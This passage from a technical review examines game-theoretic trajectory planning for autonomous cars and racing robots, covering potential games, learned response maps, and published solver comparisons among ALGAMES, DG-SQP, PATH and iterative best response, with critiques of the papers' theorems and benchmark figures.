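The weights must be positive, so they cannot rescue the chaser-evader game, where the two off-diagonal entries have opposite signs.

For more than two cars, Bhatt and colleagues prove that a potential exists if each car treats all the others alike, or if all the others treat it alike. Both are cases of a broader condition. Let $c_{ij}$ be the weight that car $i$ puts on closeness to car $j$. For three cars, suitable player weights exist if

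$$c_{12}\,c_{23}\,c_{31} = c_{21}\,c_{32}\,c_{13}.$$

The condition fails if, for example, each car mostly avoids the next one in a circle.

Their main theorem also lets the weights change from step to step, but it can fail in that case. Suppose two cars are far apart, so that $D = 0$, and car 1 must move one unit in two steps at a cost of $\tfrac12(u_0^2 + u_1^2)$. Its best plan is to move half a unit at each step. If $c_2$ is 1 at the first step and 3 at the second, the potential multiplies car 1's effort terms by these factors, and minimising it moves car 1 by $3/4$ and then $1/4$. That costs car 1 $5/16$ instead of $1/4$, so the result is not an equilibrium. The theorem holds if the weights are constant over time.

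Bhatt and colleagues tested constant weights on a linear-quadratic game from 200 random starts. The minimiser of the potential matched the exact open-loop equilibrium to numerical precision. In a simulation where three robots had to change places, the robot with the largest closeness weight yielded most.

### Racing with a potential

Jia, Bhatt and Mehr (2023), in *RAPID*, built a racing planner on this idea. Each car's cost is minus its own progress along the track, plus $\alpha$ times its squared distances to the other cars at every step. In the potential, the distance between each pair of cars appears once:

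$$P = -\sum_i r(x^i_N) + \alpha\sum_k\sum_{i<j} d(x^i_k, x^j_k)^2,$$

where $r$ measures progress. A hard limit prevents the cars from getting too close. Rewarding closeness makes a leading car block and a trailing car catch up. The planner uses a larger $\alpha$ when the other cars are near, with the threshold and both values of $\alpha$ tuned by hand.

In 50 simulated two-car races, the planner won 36 against iterative best response with a sensitivity term. It took 0.051 seconds on average to compute a plan, compared with 0.215 for its opponent. Many of its wins came from pushing the other car against the outer edge of the first corner, where that car got stuck. Against planners that treated the other cars as moving obstacles, the average times were:

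| Cars | RAPID (seconds) | Best response with sensitivity term (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.078 | 0.217 |
| 5 | 0.229 | 0.637 |
| 10 | 0.548 | 1.456 |

Both methods take about seven times as long with ten cars as with two, so the method of Jia and colleagues is faster by a roughly constant factor of 2.7. This does not support their conclusion that it scales better. With five or more cars, planning takes longer than the 0.1-second time step.

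They also raced small quadcopters against the same kind of obstacle-avoiding planner. Their drone won all ten races when it started behind a single slower opponent, and eight of ten when it started ahead of a faster one. Against two opponents on a narrower track, it won 11 of 15. The opponents did not use the cost function that the drone's planner assumed for them, so these races test how well the planner competes, not whether its plans are equilibria.

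### Whether a potential rules out competition

Zhu and Borrelli object that a potential game cannot contain zero-sum terms and therefore cannot capture direct competition. Their own races are a counterexample. Let $E^i$ be car $i$'s control effort and $s^i$ its final progress. Car 1's cost is

$$J^1 = E^1 - q_1s^1 + r_1s^2,$$

and car 2's has the same form. Since each car has its own dynamics, $s^2$ does not change when car 1 deviates. The term $r_1s^2$ therefore has no effect on car 1's choices, and the game has the potential

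$$P = E^1 + E^2 - q_1s^1 - q_2s^2.$$

Two teammates who both wanted to get far along the track could minimise the same function. The cars share the collision constraint, and DG-SQP uses the same multiplier for both, so the matrix $L$ is exactly symmetric. Averaging $L$ with its transpose therefore changes nothing in these races, and DG-SQP's success in them is not evidence that it works under strong asymmetry.

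The objection does hold when the players react to the same quantity in opposite ways. If two players have the costs $J$ and $-J$, the joint matrix is symmetric only if the mixed derivative of $J$ is zero, so that $J$ splits into a part for each player. A potential game therefore cannot represent a car that tries to match its rival's sideways position while the rival tries to get clear of it. It also cannot represent one-sided coupling, as in the asymmetric race from Zhu and Borrelli's conference paper. The closeness term in *RAPID* has the same sign for every car, so the trailing car is also rewarded for staying near the leader, and only the reward for progress makes it pass. Zhu and Borrelli are therefore right that the planner gets its competitive behaviour from a heuristic and from switching $\alpha$.

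### Games that almost have a potential

If $P$ matches every player's cost changes to within $\alpha$ (here an error bound, not the weight in *RAPID*), then at a minimum of $P$ no player can gain more than $\alpha$ by deviating. *α-RACER* (2024) uses this idea by training a neural network on simulated races to approximate a potential, then optimising that approximation during the race. Its players choose the parameters of a driving policy instead of a control sequence, so the result is not an open-loop equilibrium.

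Zhang and colleagues keep the asymmetric part of the game, so their method can reach an exact local equilibrium. Their measure of asymmetry must be below 1 for the repeated passes to converge. It is 0 for the separation game and $b$ for the chaser-evader game, where best-response iteration also stops converging at $b = 1$.

### A response map in place of one player's conditions

A potential requires knowing every player's cost. Rabbani and colleagues consider a player 1 who does not know player 2's cost or constraints but has data on how player 2 responds. Let $Z_i$ stack player $i$'s states and controls, and let $B_2(Z_1)$ be player 2's best response to $Z_1$. The reduced system keeps player 1's KKT conditions, with $Z_2$ held fixed in them, and replaces all of player 2's conditions by one equation:

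$$\nabla_{Z_1}\mathcal{L}^1(Z_1, \Lambda_1 \mid Z_2) = 0, \quad \text{player 1's constraints and complementarity conditions}, \quad Z_2 = B_2(Z_1),$$

where $\Lambda_1$ contains player 1's multipliers. Player 2's costates and multipliers disappear. So do the complementarity conditions that decide which of its constraints bind, because the map already accounts for them.

In the separation game with $w = 2$, player 1's condition is $4v_1 - 2v_2 = 2$ and the map is $v_2 = (v_1-1)/2$. Substituting the map into the condition gives $3v_1 = 1$, so $v_1 = 1/3$ and $v_2 = -1/3$. Substituting it into the cost before differentiating would give the Stackelberg outcome, $v_1 = 0.4$, as before. An optimiser that minimises $J_1$ with the map as an ordinary constraint returns the same outcome, because the multiplier on that constraint brings the response's slope back in. To find the Nash equilibrium, a program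 must instead pass player 1's KKT conditions to the solver as equations, as Rabbani and colleagues do.

The reduction keeps the families of equilibria that shared constraints produce. In the road-sharing game, player 2's best response is $\min(\tfrac12, 1 - u^1)$. Every split with $u^1$ between $\tfrac12$ and $1$ still solves the reduced system, whose Jacobian is singular because this best response repeats the shared limit.

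### The trained map

For their racing test, Rabbani and colleagues trained a small neural network as the map. It takes player 2's initial state and player 1's planned states over ten steps of 0.05 seconds, and outputs player 2's acceleration and steering at each step. It has three hidden layers, with 128, 128 and 64 units. A squashing function keeps the outputs within their limits, and the known car model converts them into a trajectory. Player 2's predicted motion is therefore always physically possible, although it may still collide with player 1.

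The training set had 27,067 trajectories. The loss function penalised errors in the controls and in the resulting states, as well as predicted collisions, with more weight on early steps. On validation data, the typical (root-mean-square) errors were:

| Quantity | Error | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| acceleration | 0.155 m/s² | limit of 2 m/s² |
| steering | 0.073 rad | limit of 0.436 rad |
| progress along the track | 0.8 cm | |
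| sideways position | 2.4 cm | track 1 m wide |
| overall position | 2.5 cm | safety distance of 25 cm |

The sideways error is three times the progress error, and sideways position often determines whether a pass is safe. In the worst predicted violation of the safety constraint, the cars were about 17 cm apart instead of the required 25 cm.

A map also gives only one response when player 2 has several best responses. If the data contain passes on the left and on the right from similar positions, a network trained to minimise squared error tends to predict a path between them, which may go through the other car.

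### The gap in the equilibrium theorem

Rabbani and colleagues state that, with an exact map, any solution of the reduced system is a local open-loop GNE. The proof is sound for player 2, because $B_2$ returns a best response by definition. For player 1, it infers from the first-order conditions that no nearby plan is better, which is invalid without convexity or a curvature condition. The earlier game where one player wants to get away from zero gives a counterexample if that player is made player 1. Player 2's exact response is then $u^2 = -u^1/2$, and player 1's first-order condition is $-2u^1 - 3u^2 = 0$. The only solution is $(0,0)$, where $u^1 = 0$ is player 1's worst choice given $u^2 = 0$.

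The standard regularity conditions they mention make the KKT conditions necessary for a minimum, but not sufficient. The theorem becomes correct if player 1's binding constraints have positive multipliers and its Lagrangian has positive curvature in every direction those constraints allow.

### Errors in the map and infeasible cases

Rabbani and colleagues propose the residual $\|Z_2 - \hat B_2(Z_1)\|$, where $\hat B_2$ is a trained map, as a measure of the solution's distance from equilibrium. The solver drives this residual to zero, so a small value at a solution means only that player 2's plan agrees with the network. The relevant quantity is the distance from player 2's plan to its true best response, or how much player 2 could still reduce its cost. Measuring either requires player 2's cost function, which is available in offline tests but not during a race.

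A small error in the map can move the solution a long way. In the separation game, suppose that the map is too high by $\delta$, and let $s = w/(2+w)$ be the slope of each player's response. The solution then shifts by

$$\Delta v_1 = \frac{s\,\delta}{1-s^2}, \qquad \Delta v_2 = \frac{\delta}{1-s^2}.$$

For $w = 2$ the shifts are $\tfrac23\delta$ and $\tfrac43\delta$. For $w = 1000$ both are about $250\delta$, so $\delta = 0.01$ moves the solution from $(0.25, -0.25)$ to about $(2.75, 2.26)$. Player 1's plan is then an exact best response and player 2's is within 0.01 of its best response, but the plans are far from the equilibrium. The amplification has the same cause as the slow convergence of best-response iteration in this game.

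Shared constraints make the result even more sensitive to errors in the map. If the map in the road-sharing game gives player 2 a share that is 0.01 too large, the only solution is $(0.49, 0.51)$. If the share is 0.01 too small, the shared limit never binds and player 1 takes the whole road. If player 1 also needs at least 0.6 of the road, the exact game still has equilibria, but with player 2's share 0.01 too large, the two shares always add up to 1.01, so the reduced system has no solution.

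Errors of this kind may explain some of the failures in the racing test. Rabbani and colleagues ran the optimiser IPOPT on the reduced system from 1,200 starting positions, with the cars at most 0.7 metres apart. It solved 840 cases and reported 358 as infeasible. Rabbani and colleagues attribute most of the failures to infeasibility under the embedded map, not to slow convergence. But IPOPT reports infeasibility when it gets stuck at a point where no small change reduces the constraint violation, so a solution may exist elsewhere. Some of the 358 games may also have had no equilibrium, and player 1's complementarity conditions are difficult for IPOPT even with a perfect map. Running the same starts with an exact response map would help to separate these causes. For practical use, Rabbani and colleagues suggest larger safety margins and a check for situations unlike the training data.

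## How the methods compare in tests

The methods rank differently in different published tests. Le Cleac'h and colleagues found iterative best response (IBR) 4 to 10 times slower than their joint solver, ALGAMES. In a racing test by Rabbani and colleagues, IBR was faster and more reliable than the joint solver DG-SQP. PATH solved 97% of the lane-change games in one study and hardly any of the longest races in another. Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the games, and some from what each study counted as a solution.

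### Merging traffic

Le Cleac'h and colleagues compared ALGAMES with iLQGames, which computes feedback strategies and enforces constraints through a fixed penalty. Both solvers planned five seconds of driving and stopped once the largest constraint violation was at most $10^{-3}$. The average times over 100 runs were:

| Scenario | Players | ALGAMES | iLQGames |
|---|---|---|---|
| ramp merging | 2 | 38 ms | 104 ms |
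| ramp merging | 3 | 89 ms | 197 ms |
| ramp merging | 4 | 860 ms | 705 ms |
| intersection | 2 | 50 ms | 752 ms |
| intersection | 3 | 116 ms | 362 ms |
| intersection | 4 | 509 ms | 1,905 ms |

ALGAMES was faster than iLQGames in five of the six cases. Its largest lead was a factor of 15 at the two-player intersection, partly because iLQGames needed a higher penalty there. iLQGames was faster in the four-car merge, because ALGAMES took almost ten times as long as it did with three cars. Cubic growth in the work per iteration explains only a factor of 2.4, so most of the increase probably came from extra iterations.

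A larger test used three merging cars and 1,000 random starts. ALGAMES failed on 5 of them and iLQGames on 3. On average, ALGAMES took 110 ms and 9 iterations, and iLQGames took 350 ms and 41 iterations. The claim that ALGAMES is three times faster is based on these times. The starts differed by at most about 1 m in position, 3% in speed and 2.5 degrees in heading, so all 1,000 were small variations on one merge. The two solvers compute different equilibria, so the test compares how quickly each reaches an acceptable plan, not how well each solves the same equations.

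ALGAMES did not show the oscillation that sometimes kept iLQGames from converging. It also needed no retuning between scenes, which matters because a car cannot stop in traffic to retune its solver.

When a car re-solves the game continually, the previous plan is a good starting guess. ALGAMES updated a three-second merging plan in 14 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 72 ms. Some updates therefore took far longer, and a controller has to allow for them.

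Le Cleac'h and colleagues also tested whether solving a game improves driving. In 100 simulated merges onto a crowded highway, a car whose planner assumed the others would keep a constant velocity let all of them pass first in 85% of runs. With ALGAMES, the car merged between the others in 96% of runs. The first planner's predictions were crude, and a better predictor might have reduced the difference.

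In their conference paper, Zhu and Borrelli recreated the three-car merge to test DG-SQP, with 20 steps and 1,000 starts. DG-SQP converged in 99.3% of runs, which is no real difference from the 99.5% published for ALGAMES (7 failures against 5). DG-SQP took 0.46 seconds on average, about four times as long as ALGAMES, but the two times were measured on different computers. Zhu and Borrelli attribute the gap mainly to their code being in Python, while ALGAMES is in Julia, which is compiled.

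### Longer horizons and sharper bends

Racing separates the two solvers. Zhu and Borrelli placed two cars at the start of a bend of 45, 75 or 90 degrees and solved the game over 10, 15, 20 and 25 steps of 0.1 seconds. They drew 200 random starts for each of the 12 combinations and gave both solvers the same initial guess. A run counted as solved if it met the first-order conditions to within $10^{-3}$ in at most 50 iterations. Adding up the three bends gives the following numbers of solved games, out of 600 per horizon:

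| Steps | DG-SQP | ALGAMES |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 598 |
| 15 | 595 | 584 |
| 20 | 587 | 536 |
| 25 | 526 | 450 |

DG-SQP and ALGAMES perform equally well at 10 steps, and both get worse as the horizon grows, ALGAMES more quickly. The widest gap was on the 75-degree bend at 25 steps, where DG-SQP solved 169 of 200 games and ALGAMES solved 136. DG-SQP's average time rose from about 0.03 seconds at 10 steps to between 0.5 and 0.9 seconds at 25, so it takes several time steps to compute a plan at the longest horizon.

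About two thirds of the failed ALGAMES runs diverged, and its failed runs generally ended with plans that broke the constraints, whereas failed DG-SQP runs usually stayed feasible. Zhu and Borrelli attribute this feasibility to the linearised constraints that DG-SQP imposes at every iteration.

On a complete racetrack, with 15 steps and 1,000 starts, DG-SQP solved 814 games and ALGAMES 618. Zhu and Borrelli report a 32% improvement, which is relative to ALGAMES's count; the difference is about 20 percentage points. Both solvers did much worse than on single bends at the same horizon, where DG-SQP solved 99% of games and ALGAMES 97%. The cars started within 1.2 car lengths of each other, and DG-SQP failed most often where the track curved sharply. The counts of DG-SQP's outcomes add up to 1,012 instead of 1,000, so at least one is slightly wrong, but the error is too small to change the ranking.

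A more serious caveat is that these races used Zhu and Borrelli's own Python version of ALGAMES, and the original code might have done better or worse.

### PATH in races and lane changes

In a later article, Zhu and Borrelli compared DG-SQP with PATH using one-tenth-scale model cars on an L-shaped track. They drew 500 starts, again with the cars close together, and ran both solvers over 15, 20 and 25 steps to a tolerance of $10^{-4}$. They solved each game in exact track coordinates and with the approximate progress variable.

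DG-SQP did better than PATH on the exact game at every horizon, but both did worse as the horizon grew. At 25 steps, the approximate model raised DG-SQP's success rate to over 85%, which Zhu and Borrelli describe as a gain of about 87 times. These figures imply that DG-SQP solved 5 exact games and about 435 approximate ones. If it had solved 4 exact games, a gain of 87 times would mean success from only 70% of the starts, and if it had solved 6, it would mean more successes than starts.

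The 87-fold gain is consistent, but it is so large because PATH solved at most 4 of the exact games at that horizon. On the approximate games, DG-SQP solved about six times as many as PATH, so PATH solved roughly 70 out of 500.

With a more detailed car model that includes tyre forces, and starting plans that followed a racing line, the approximate model's gain for DG-SQP at 25 steps was smaller, at somewhat more than threefold. Either change could explain the smaller gain, because both were made together. PATH's success on the approximate game dropped sharply with this car model. In a third test, with full-size cars at the first hairpin of the Austin Formula 1 track, DG-SQP solved 77 of 100 approximate games at 25 steps, more than three times as many as PATH.

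DG-SQP took up to two minutes on some of its successful runs at the hairpin. If the steps were 0.1 seconds long, as on the small track, the plan covered 2.5 seconds of racing. Zhu and Borrelli attribute the slowness to the quadratic programs and the Python code, and they expect real-time solutions to be difficult even in a faster language. They report no times for PATH, which solves linear systems in compiled code. With a time limit suited to driving, DG-SQP's lead could shrink or disappear.

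Tuning may also have favoured DG-SQP. Zhu and Borrelli searched a grid of regularisation settings for DG-SQP on the small track but report no such search for PATH, whose regularisation is off by default.

PATH looks much better in Fridovich-Keil's tests. He compared it with his interior-point solver on 1,024 lane-change games, each with two cars and ten steps, using a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ for both solvers. PATH solved 996 games and the interior-point solver solved all of them. On 1,024 random convex quadratic programs, about half of them infeasible, PATH solved slightly more, with 437. The interior-point solver solved 431 when run one at a time and 424 as a batch, so it missed at least six solvable problems.

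These results are consistent with those from racing. A lane change over ten steps is a much easier problem than 25 steps through a chicane, and the interior-point solver also does worse on long horizons. Even with good starting guesses, it solved 92% of problems at 30 steps but only 57% at 50, and without them its success rate fell sharply. Fridovich-Keil gives no success rates for PATH at those horizons, so the tests do not show which solver is more reliable on long games.

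For speed, the total times for the 1,024 lane-change games were:

| Method | Total time | Speed relative to PATH |
|---|---|---|
| PATH, one game at a time | 46.4 s | 1 |
| interior point, one game at a time | 0.97 s | 48 |
| interior point, batch on 32 threads | 0.44 s | 106 |

On these games, batching contributes only a factor of about two to the speedup. The other factor of 48 comes from the solver itself, partly because it uses the fast sparse linear solver KLU. Fridovich-Keil's conclusion that batching provides the decisive speedup fits the quadratic programs better, where the interior-point solver was slower than PATH on one problem at a time but 6.8 times faster in a batch. The batch figures also compare the interior-point solver on 32 threads with PATH on one, although a user could run several copies of PATH in parallel.

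### When best responses come first

Le Cleac'h and colleagues found IBR slower than ALGAMES in a test where only collision penalties in the costs linked the players and both methods had to bring the residual below $10^{-4}$.

Rabbani and colleagues raced their two cars around a quarter circle with a radius of 3.5 metres. DG-SQP and IBR played the same ten-step games as the response-map method, from the same 1,200 starts. All three ran on a single processor thread with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. DG-SQP and IBR knew both players' costs, while the response-map method used its trained network for player 2. The times below cover only the solved games, and the last column gives the share of solved games in which the cars came closer than the safety distance:

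| Method | Solved | Median time | 95th percentile | Too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBR | 88.4% | 0.24 s | 0.84 s | 8.39% |
| response map | 70.0% | 0.84 s | 2.20 s | 7.14% |
| DG-SQP | 62.0% | 0.70 s | 7.34 s | 0.81% |

IBR usually finished in two rounds, and 95% of its successful runs took at most three. This may be due to the structure of the game. As in Zhu and Borrelli's races, the rival's progress appears in player 1's cost but does not affect player 1's choices. If player 2's cost has the same form, only the collision constraint links the cars. The first car to respond would then take its best line, the other would make way, and the first would have no reason to change its plan. Similarly, only the shared limit linked the players in the road-sharing game, where sequential best response stopped after one sweep.

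With penalties in the costs, by contrast, each player's response changes the slope of the other player's cost, so the players keep adjusting to each other, as they did in the separation game. The results of both studies therefore agree with the theory of best responses, even though they rank the methods differently.

IBR also has an easier task in the race because it can stop at any equilibrium in a family, whereas DG-SQP searches for a normalised equilibrium, which may not exist in this case.

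Some starts made the problem impossible to solve, because Rabbani and colleagues' sampling rules required the 25 cm safety distance only at the initial moment. For example, the rules allow a car moving at 2 m/s to start 26 cm behind a stationary one. After one step it will be 16 cm behind, whatever either driver does.

A lack of solutions can explain only some of the failures. IBR converged on 1,061 starts, so at most 139 had no solution. DG-SQP failed on 456 starts and the response-map method on 360, so at least 317 of DG-SQP's failures and 221 of the response map's were on starts where IBR had converged. The response-map method mostly reported infeasible problems, but the main cause of its failures was probably errors in the network or trouble in the optimiser.

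The collision percentages correspond to 89 solved games for IBR, 60 for the response map and 6 for DG-SQP. If these games are not counted as solved, IBR solves 81.0% of all starts, the response map 65.0% and DG-SQP 61.5%, so the ranking stays the same. The check counts any shortfall in distance, however small. The solvers work with squared distances, and an error of $10^{-6}$ in the square of 25 cm is a shortfall of only two thousandths of a millimetre. In the response-map method, the constraint errors of successful runs clustered near the numerical tolerance. A collision rate of 7% or 8% may therefore mean that many plans sat exactly on the safety limit, not that the cars would have crashed.

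Rabbani and colleagues also compared methods in pairs by player 1's cost, using only the starts that both methods had solved. The response map's median cost was slightly lower than either baseline's. This is little evidence about the quality of the equilibrium, because when a game has a family of equilibria, a lower cost for player 1 may simply mean a higher one for player 2, as when one player in the road-sharing game takes the whole road.

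### Timings for linear-quadratic games

For games with quadratic costs and linear constraints, Bemporad timed three methods on one laptop. In his example with three players and four shared constraints, the mixed-integer program found each equilibrium in 5 to 10 ms, while the Levenberg–Marquardt method took 230 ms. Proximal ADMM, in which the players take turns making small penalised improvements to their own choices, took 14 ms and 229 rounds.

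On random games with more players, the mixed-integer program was about 100 times faster than Levenberg–Marquardt and was also faster than proximal ADMM. But its solve time grew faster than proximal ADMM's when Bemporad kept five players and raised the number of constraints to as many as 300, because each constraint adds a binary variable. The methods also had different tasks, since the mixed-integer program accepted any GNE and the other two computed a normalised one.

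In a control example that re-solved a three-player game at every step, computing each equilibrium took between 4 and 66 ms. A single optimisation of the players' summed costs took between 0.6 and 2.8 ms, but it does not generally give a Nash equilibrium.

Run times can vary widely even for one program on one computer. In another of Bemporad's examples, the first run took 1.4 seconds and later runs averaged 0.03 seconds, because the software compiles the code during the first run. Fridovich-Keil kept compilation out of the measurements by timing every solver after a warm-up run.

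### What counted as solved

DG-SQP appears in three of these studies, so it shows how much a success rate depends on the test:

| Test | Steps | Tolerance | Solved by DG-SQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| single bends | 10 | $10^{-3}$ | 100% |
| single bends | 25 | $10^{-3}$ | 88% |
| full racetrack | 15 | $10^{-3}$ | 81% |
| L-shaped track, exact model | 25 | $10^{-4}$ | 1% |
| L-shaped track, approximate model | 25 | $10^{-4}$ | about 87% |
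| Austin hairpin, approximate model | 25 | $10^{-4}$ | 77% |
| quarter circle | 10 | $10^{-6}$ | 62% |

This solver's success rate varies more between studies than the difference between any two solvers in a single test. Success rates from different studies therefore cannot be used to compare solvers.

At ten steps, DG-SQP solved all 600 games in Zhu and Borrelli's tests but only 62% in those of Rabbani and colleagues, whose tolerance was 1,000 times tighter. DG-SQP is guaranteed only linear convergence. If each iteration halves the error, three more digits of accuracy take ten more iterations, whereas Newton's method would need one or two near a solution. Of the games DG-SQP solved in the tests by Rabbani and colleagues, the slowest 5% took about 255 iterations or more, and would have counted as failures under the earlier limit of 50. The impossible starts also lowered the success rate,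 so the tolerance may explain only part of the difference.

Similar tolerances may also apply to different measures of the residual. Le Cleac'h and colleagues require the sum of the absolute values of all entries to be below $10^{-2}$, while Zhu and Borrelli limit the largest entry. A residual with 1,000 entries of $0.0005$ passes a limit of $10^{-3}$ on the largest entry, but its sum is $0.5$, far above $10^{-2}$.

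All the joint solvers in these tests reported success when first-order conditions were met, without checking each player's curvature, so their success rates may include points that are not equilibria. IBR partly avoids this problem, but it can still stop at a saddle if its inner solver accepts any point that satisfies first-order conditions.

Most of these studies tested a method that their authors had designed, and in most of them that method performed best. Authors usually know their own solver's settings best, and they choose the games. Rabbani and colleagues are the exception, since their method was slower and less reliable than IBR. They state that they aimed to plan without knowing the opponent's cost, not to beat solvers that know it. IBR's lead in their race is therefore unlikely to come from favourable tuning.

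The safest comparisons are between methods that ran from the same starting points with the same stopping test. Even then, iteration counts are not comparable, because a DG-SQP iteration solves a quadratic program, an ALGAMES iteration solves linear systems, and a round of IBR solves a whole trajectory problem for each player. Solve times are comparable if the programs ran on the same machine and in similar languages, but they should include failed runs, because a robot has to wait for those too.

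Across the studies, the games became harder to solve as the horizon grew. Success fell for DG-SQP and ALGAMES on the single bends and for Fridovich-Keil's solver in lane changes, and the exact races became harder for both DG-SQP and PATH. The tests come from different research groups and use different tolerances, so the trend is unlikely to be an artefact of one set-up.

A common test would make the rankings easier to trust. For each set of plans a method returns, one can optimise each player's plan separately, with the rivals' plans held fixed, and record how much that player's cost falls. This reduction is in the units of the cost and means the same for IBR, a joint solver or a learned map. For two cars, the test takes two ordinary trajectory optimisations per start, which is practical offline. Bemporad recommends this check for his own solver, but none of the driving and racing comparisons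 reports it.
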